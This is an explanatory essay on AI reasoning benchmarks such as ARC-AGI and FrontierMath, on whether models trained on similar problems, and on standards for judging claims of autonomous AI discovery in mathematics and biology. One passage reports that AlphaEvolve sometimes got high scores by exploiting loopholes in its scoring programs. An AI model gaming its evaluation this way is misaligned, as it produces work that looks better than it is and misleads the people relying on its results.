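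Whether a problem counts as a new instance or a new type depends on what the solver has practised. A cryptic crossword clue baffles a beginner but is routine for someone who does the crossword every day. It is hard to judge what language models have practised, because developers rarely disclose everything they used in training. Much of the argument over recent test scores is about how new the problems were to the models.

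### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet built his definition of intelligence around this difficulty. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to comparing AI with people by their skill at particular tasks, because a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can "buy" any level of skill. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his measure is roughly

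intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. The formula does not include computing power. If two programs with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is far more intelligent.

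*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to this kind of efficiency. But it also says it is hard to deny that learning new skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence, and a test of unfamiliar problems relies only on this weaker claim.

### A puzzle with an unstated rule

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. As *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains, the tasks require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, not language or facts about the world.

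Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) includes removing everything except the largest structure among its examples of typical rules. An invented task shows how a solver might find this rule. In the first pair, the input has a blue shape of seven cells on the left and a red shape of three cells on the right, and only the blue shape remains in the output. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left-hand shape or the largest shape. In the second pair, a red shape of nine cells on the right remains and a blue shape of four cells disappears. Only "keep the largest" fits both pairs, so if the test grid contains a yellow shape of six cells and a grey shape of five, the solver should keep the yellow one.

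Countless stranger rules also fit, such as "keep the largest shape unless the grid contains purple". People use their priors to rule these out, and a program needs similar priors from its design or training.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made solvers combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper (2026).

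### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The rules and the goal are unstated. The official instructions to a model are to win the game it is playing, and they include how to submit a move.

One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves, which routes are open, what happens on meeting a guard, and how the patrols move. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testers gave Astra programming tools, and it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for the combat rules and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what appeared on the screen, which would reveal mistakes in Astra's understanding of the game.

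Players get little confirmation that they have understood the goal until they finish a level. The first level is a tutorial that a player can sometimes win by luck. In the game ls20, random play wins it once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, and the designers aimed to keep random play from winning any of them more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for that level is

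S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person on a level earns a quarter of the credit. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the total and the fifth contributes 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first four levels at the human pace scores 10/15, or 67 percent. If it needs twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 17 percent.

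This formula makes low scores hard to interpret, because a score close to zero does not mean the model understood nothing. A model could score 0.5 percent on five-level games by finishing every tutorial with about 3.7 times as many actions as a person and failing every later level. It could get the same score by finishing a few levels efficiently and failing the rest.

Humans can solve 100 percent of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers kept only games that met this standard. The baseline for each level is roughly the median performance of the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so matching it is harder than matching a typical person who tries the level.

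### How quickly the scores rose

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose in 2024, when competitors began training their models further on each task's examples, and OpenAI's reasoning models then raised them further. In May 2025 the best models still scored under 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent.

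| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Scores rose even faster on the third version. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, and three months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, a test setup in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

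ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise since September may come from the more generous setup, so these scores don't show how much the models themselves improved on Astra.

In the same list, scores on the older puzzles are a poor guide to scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 percent. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, these models should have done much better on ARC-AGI-3. They may have learned only to solve grid puzzles, or they may lack the ability to explore, which the puzzles did not require.

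### Training on similar problems

A developer can make a new type of problem familiar to a model without seeing the test. The model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times covers so many possible rules that the hidden test puzzles will closely resemble something the model has practised.

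*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen plenty of ARC material, but many of the puzzles are public, and knowing the colours doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

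The third version makes such preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are more difficult and mostly use different mechanics. The designers also checked for games that were too similar. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Developers could still train on exploration games in general once the format was public, a possibility that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises for Opus 5. ARC Prize credited the model's 30.2 percent score to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models and improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC Prize's test. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making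 a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. A newer model doing worse on one game is weak evidence, and the test cannot show what data Anthropic used. But a private test that developers have had no reason to prepare for is a good way to check for such training, and the smaller gain on Witness suggests that the jump on ARC-AGI-3 is partly specific to its format.

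### What the solutions cost

Early successes were expensive. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per task, and 88 percent at over $1,000 per task. In November 2025, less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro matched the lower score for 49 cents per task, about 1/400 of the cost.

ARC-AGI-2 went through a similar stage. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Poetiq's refinement system, which repeatedly revised its answers, scored 54 percent at $30 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24 percent at 20 cents per task. Extra computation can therefore make up for some weakness on the puzzles, but the later fall in cost shows that heavy spending was needed only temporarily.

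Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Astra's runs at lower reasoning settings scored worse but cost more, between $37,000 and $50,000, so its high score did not come from higher total spending. More thinking before each move apparently saved money by avoiding wasted moves.

Astra also needed less experience with a game than people did. When it could keep its hidden reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected an AI that could solve the games to need much more exploration than a person. Its staff now see a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

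This is strong evidence of sample efficiency within a session, but not that pretraining is efficient or that the system can add lasting skills. Chollet's definition counts training data as experience and general knowledge as priors, so a system can match the number of actions people take without matching their intelligence.

### Seeing the puzzle and reasoning about it

Some of the difficulty may lie in perception. Language models usually read a grid as a long string of numbers, in which two vertically adjacent cells can be 30 numbers apart. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a November 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that solvers should instead treat each task as turning one image into another. The researchers trained a small vision model from scratch on ARC data and reached 60.4 percent on ARC-AGI-1 by combining several models.

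Cognizant later did better with a network that preserves the grid's two-dimensional layout. It has 75 million weights, very few by current standards, and was trained only on ARC data. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one processor. The network solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2.

A network that can only do ARC puzzles can thus match the o3 preview's 75 percent, though on the public tasks instead of hidden ones. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 alone is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the ARC definition may be so tight that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and these small networks support that objection, at least for ARC-AGI-1.

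Poor perception explains less of the failure on the games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent when researchers added software with a hand-made strategy. It read the screen the same way both times, so it could evidently see well enough to win but couldn't work out the strategy.

### Changing the surface and raising the difficulty

If a solver has grasped a rule, small changes in presentation should not matter much. Khoja and Hiscott describe ARC puzzles that models failed when the puzzles were enlarged, which suggests that a correct answer may depend on irrelevant details. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people played disguised games, showed that people have some of the same weakness. A fair robustness test should compare how much the same change reduces the performance of people and models.

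*PotARCin* (2026) proposes another check for ARC-AGI-1, where scores are now close to the maximum. The check is whether a model that produces the correct grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks. In the invented puzzle above, for instance, a solver that understood the rule could also say which of several new pairs broke it, while one that had only matched a familiar pattern might not be able to.

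Raising the difficulty tests whether a method keeps working when the solution gets longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs, even when the instructions included the procedure for solving the puzzle. They took this as a sign that the models don't reason in a general way.

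A rebuttal by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed much of the collapse on the test. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take at least 1,023 moves and 15 take at least 32,767. Writing out every move could exceed the limit on answer length, but models could write a short program that solved the 15-disc puzzle. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers scored models as failing when they didn't solve them.

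The rebuttal is convincing about the impossible puzzles and the longest answers. It is weaker for failures well below the length limit, because many textbooks contain a program for the Tower of Hanoi, which a model can reproduce without working anything out. Carrying out a thousand steps without a mistake is also a useful ability in itself. Even a solver that understands the method perfectly has only a 36 percent chance of completing 1,023 steps if it has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each one right. A better test would use an invented puzzle and measure separately whether the model finds the method and whether it can carry it out.

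### FrontierMath Tier 4

Unlike the ARC tests, FrontierMath Tier 4 requires a lot of knowledge. Specialists wrote its research-level mathematics problems for Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that its writer knows and a program can check. The problems are unpublished, so a model can't find the answers online.

When the test launched in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, QbitAI reports, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

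The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, and the update that produced it addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the original could have lowered early scores, but not by much. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5 percent would have solved only about 9 percent of the rest.

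A more serious doubt is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so they may not have been new to its models even though they were unpublished. Most are also new instances in the sense used here, because a solver can make a lot of progress by combining known techniques. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models do best where they have extensive knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and mathematics has both. Tier 4 results are therefore weak evidence about fields that lack them. The results are much more useful for judging forecasts, since anyone who expected models to need many years to solve hard, unseen mathematics problems was wrong.

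### What ARC Prize concluded

The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited that score against the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. The argument was sound, because a system that fails puzzles most people can solve lacks something people have. But a score of 95 percent would not show that a system is AGI, because it would remove only one of the reasons for doubt.

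Before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. Forecasters who had agreed with him should have shortened their timelines, though by less if they suspect that developers trained their models for the test's format.

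ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, a small set of actions and goals chosen by a designer, whereas someone starting a business or a research project has to decide what is worth attempting. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Scoring it will be harder than counting moves, because there will be no list of right answers.

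## What would count as autonomous scientific discovery

ARC Prize can score a game because its designer knows how to win it. Nobody knows the answer to an open scientific question, so someone who claims that AI made a discovery by itself must show that the result is new and correct, and that people didn't steer the work. People can steer it by choosing the question, forming the idea, running the work, checking the result or recognizing its importance, so anyone who claims autonomy should say who did each of these.

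In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a case in which people and AI divided these steps. The problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős dated to 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 qualifies, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, some set of n numbers has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

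Astra solved the problem autonomously, but people had chosen it and knew why it mattered. Erdős posed it, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected it for a test of AI models. Astra found the idea and wrote the proof, and a program checked it. Bloom then rewrote the argument in a form he found more natural, and mathematicians still have to work out what else they can use its ideas for.

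Choosing the question can be the hardest step. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. Whoever picks the problem can also give a model hidden help by choosing one they know is within reach. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that once people know which problems AI can solve, they can give other models the same ones, even without hints. Developers should therefore say who picked each problem and from how long a list.

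### Six criteria

The standards below are suggestions, and each responds to a weakness in recent claims.

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| New to the literature | Specialists search and find no earlier solution | Someone had already published the result or a close match |
| Correct by independent check | A proof checker or an outside group confirms the result | Only the developer or its model has checked it |
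| Important to specialists | Experts said beforehand that an answer would merit a good journal | The question stayed open because few people had tried it |
| Human help disclosed | The developer publishes the prompts and says who did each step | The developer says only that AI produced the result |
| Failed attempts counted | The developer fixes the list of questions first and reports every outcome | The developer announces only successes |
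| Repeatable | The system succeeds again from a fresh start | Nobody can get the system to do it again |

An "open" label is weak evidence that a problem is new or important. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. One of them, from 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students, so they left it out of their results. Most of the other open problems that Aletheia solved were "quite elementary".

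A correct proof can also answer a different question from the one people meant. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about "density", a term with several definitions. An AI agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, but it remains open under a third.

In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. The number matters because ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a far more capable system than ten in a thousand.

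A system needs to succeed only once to make a discovery, because a proof remains valid even if the system never finds it again. But to predict what the system is likely to do next, forecasters also need to know about its failures, the help people gave it and the results of repeated attempts.

### Definitions in use

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal reached on September 6. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

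That definition does not require a discovery. An intern could complete every task without finding anything new, and OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The intern also needs supervision. Over a six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. Tasks lasting several days probably need at least as much steering, since OpenAI found that more complex tasks need more of it. OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI classifier to judge success.

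According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization, but high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of their output. That small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still decide what to study, although output is a poor measure of planning because such a decision may take only one sentence.

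OpenAI's goal for 2028 is less precise. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as intended) under human supervision, but it gives no test for whether a system qualifies. Published scales are more explicit about how humans and AI divide the work.

| Definition | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks | Set priorities, direct the work and judge results |
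| OpenAI's automated researcher | Advances AI research | Supervise |
| Top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) | Makes a detailed plan, runs experiments and reports results | Bring the question, confirm originality and decide what to publish |
| Level 4 in *ZGCM-1* (2026) | Plans, runs and revises the work | Set objectives and constraints |
| Level 5 in *ZGCM-1* | Also chooses objectives and coordinates the stages of research | Give no routine direction |

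The highest level on one scale is therefore below the highest on another. *ZGCM-1*, which introduces a model for mathematics and search, also reports how autonomously nine of its contributors thought AI could perform different parts of their work. Their ratings ranged from level 2 to level 4 and were higher for operating systems and running jobs than for design.

Feng and colleagues rate a result's importance on a scale from "negligible novelty" to "landmark breakthrough", separately from autonomy. This prevents a trivial result AI found alone from looking equivalent to an important one it found with a lot of help. They placed none of their own results in the top two categories. They also propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document what people contributed.

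*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sets a harder standard, which requires a system to keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. Its ten criteria include proposing theorems, inventing definitions and giving reasons for selecting particular results. Three leading AI models used these criteria to grade five earlier systems and often disagreed. Their grades for whether Google's AlphaEvolve creates new definitions were yes, no and partly. Because the results depend so much on the grader, these criteria could not settle whether a forecast had come true.

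Anthropic's survey question about a "Nobel-level" discovery has a similar weakness. If people chose the research question and ran the experiment while AI supplied the idea, two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a question that was easier to settle. Before sharing any results, they asked twelve collaborators how likely an AI agent's paper was to earn at least a "weak accept" from expert reviewers. The median answer was 30 percent.

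### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. The researchers who had spent months on each question reviewed the agents' work.

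The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, separate funds for experiments and full internet access. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did well at forming initial ideas and carrying out the work. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early approaches, and they reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering for the experiments. This is consistent with progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published study from its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

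The agents had trouble deciding what their experiments showed. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, then dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could help. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

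AI reviewers identified many of the same faults, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

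A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software, tried the question about tables and made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left too little to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach to the problem. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed to find an answer. Some members of the core research team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 also kept the team from testing the company's strongest model. More time alone would probably not have fixed these papers, because the main objections were to the choice of evidence, not the amount.

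The results are compatible with OpenAI's claim to have a research intern, because OpenAI's researchers themselves make the judgments that these agents got wrong. But the results are evidence against treating an intern as nearly an independent researcher, at least for the two models that Kirgis and colleagues tested, both of which predate the release of Astra.

### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures, and a model must prove or disprove each in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, selecting ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

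Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. It had no internet access or human guidance, but could run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's full run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which don't count towards the score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

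| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but made 172 attempts at 56 others without success. A few problems were well within its reach, a few more took luck or extra money, and most were too hard at these budgets, so its 3 percent score isn't its chance of solving any given problem. On a first inspection, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, which suggests that Astra wasn't just repeating one lucky idea.

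Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Forecasters who took 3 percent as the limit of AI's ability should raise their estimates, but the 17 solutions are not a benchmark score because they include work by anyone, with any amount of money and help.

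First Proof, another project, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Aletheia solved 6 of the 10 problems in the first round, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and at least one submission received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and considered novelty and citations as well as correctness. These problems all had short proofs, so they are probably easier than Bloom's. The 7 is also a combined total for four systems, so any single system may have solved fewer.

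### Why a proof is easier to check than an experiment

In Lean, a core program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from accepted axioms. Epoch AI added Comparator, a program that replays the whole proof through the kernel, confirms that the model has proved the original statement, and rejects any extra assumptions. An evaluator doesn't need to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

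SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. For 18 of Epoch's 68 conjectures, AI translated the problem into Lean and Bloom reviewed the translation. Writing a proof in Lean can also be much more work than finding it, so a model might solve a problem and still fail the test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

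Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, and this matters most when AI searches through many ideas. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 10 work. Each is tested in an experiment that detects 80 percent of the drugs that work but also gives a false positive for 5 percent of those that don't. The tests will identify about 8 drugs that work and 50 that don't, so only about 14 percent of the apparent discoveries will be real. A system that tries 1,000 proofs doesn't have this problem, because Lean rejects the wrong ones.

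Experiments are also slow and need new observations. Astra could attempt problem 74 six times, taking 5 to 19 hours per solution. It needed only the problem, its training and a library of papers. A biologist may need to grow cells for weeks, then find out whether a surprising result comes from the cells or from a contaminated sample. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested struggled to interpret even experiments that ran entirely on computers, which have none of these physical problems.

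AI is getting better at scientific tasks done on a computer. According to R&D World, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks for AI agents, compared with 24.7 percent for Fable 5. Such skills could help with analysing data or designing an experiment, but a high score would not show that a new claim about nature is true.

In a laboratory version of Epoch's test, specialists could choose a list of open questions. Before each experiment, the system would record its prediction and analysis plan. A second laboratory would then try to replicate every positive result. People could operate the equipment, as long as the system decided what to do and the developer disclosed the human help. Even a small test might take years, so autonomous discovery in mathematics could arrive well before anyone could confirm it in biology or chemistry.

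## Discoveries credited to AI since 2025

The largest claims of AI discovery since 2025 are in mathematics, where outsiders can often check the result. The human contribution is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from the company that built the system.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had improved on Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the method students learn takes 64 multiplications and Strassen's takes 49. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

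That saves only 2 percent, but the method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so the saving compounds. For matrices with about a million rows, ten rounds of the method would use about 19 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

People give AlphaEvolve a starting program and a scoring program. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program evaluates each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. Google also reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, a figure outsiders can't check.

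Writing a scoring program for AlphaEvolve takes skill, because the system can get high scores by exploiting loopholes in the program. It sometimes did this on the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

Anyone can verify the 48-multiplication method by expanding the algebra, and three mathematicians soon found a version that doesn't need complex numbers. Shmuel Winograd had already shown in 1968 how to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. His method relies on a × b equalling b × a, which is generally false for matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method can be, which makes it an advance over Winograd's.

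### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had only found papers that already contained the answers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. The search was still useful, since old results can be hard to find when their authors used different terms.

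Genuine solutions followed within months. In January 2026 Terence Tao said AI had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. People had given the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had written the proof in Lean. Tao knew of no earlier solution.

In May OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. This claim is much stronger than most earlier ones because mathematicians had studied the problem for decades. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that a system from another company, Axiom, sometimes produced a complete, machine-checked proof of an open research problem in about 24 hours. By October, Astra had also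 solved Erdős problems in Epoch AI's controlled test.

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August again raised doubts about novelty. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that Astra found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

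### Nanobodies and a disputed enzyme system

In biology, Swanson, Wu and colleagues reported in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025) that AI agents had designed small antibody fragments that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19.

The agents were copies of a language model instructed to play different roles, such as immunologist or critic. They chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones, and they chained together existing programs to propose and rank mutations. People chose the goal, gave occasional guidance and did the laboratory work. Two of the 92 designs they tested bound better to a recent variant and still bound strongly to the original virus's spike protein.

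*Nature*'s reviewers assessed the paper, but the team ran the experiments itself. A nanobody that binds to a protein in a laboratory test may not prevent or treat an infection. The result is good evidence that agents can plan part of a biology project, but weaker evidence that they can discover something new about nature, because the team already knew which protein to target and started from working nanobodies.

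On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen then gave a different account, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

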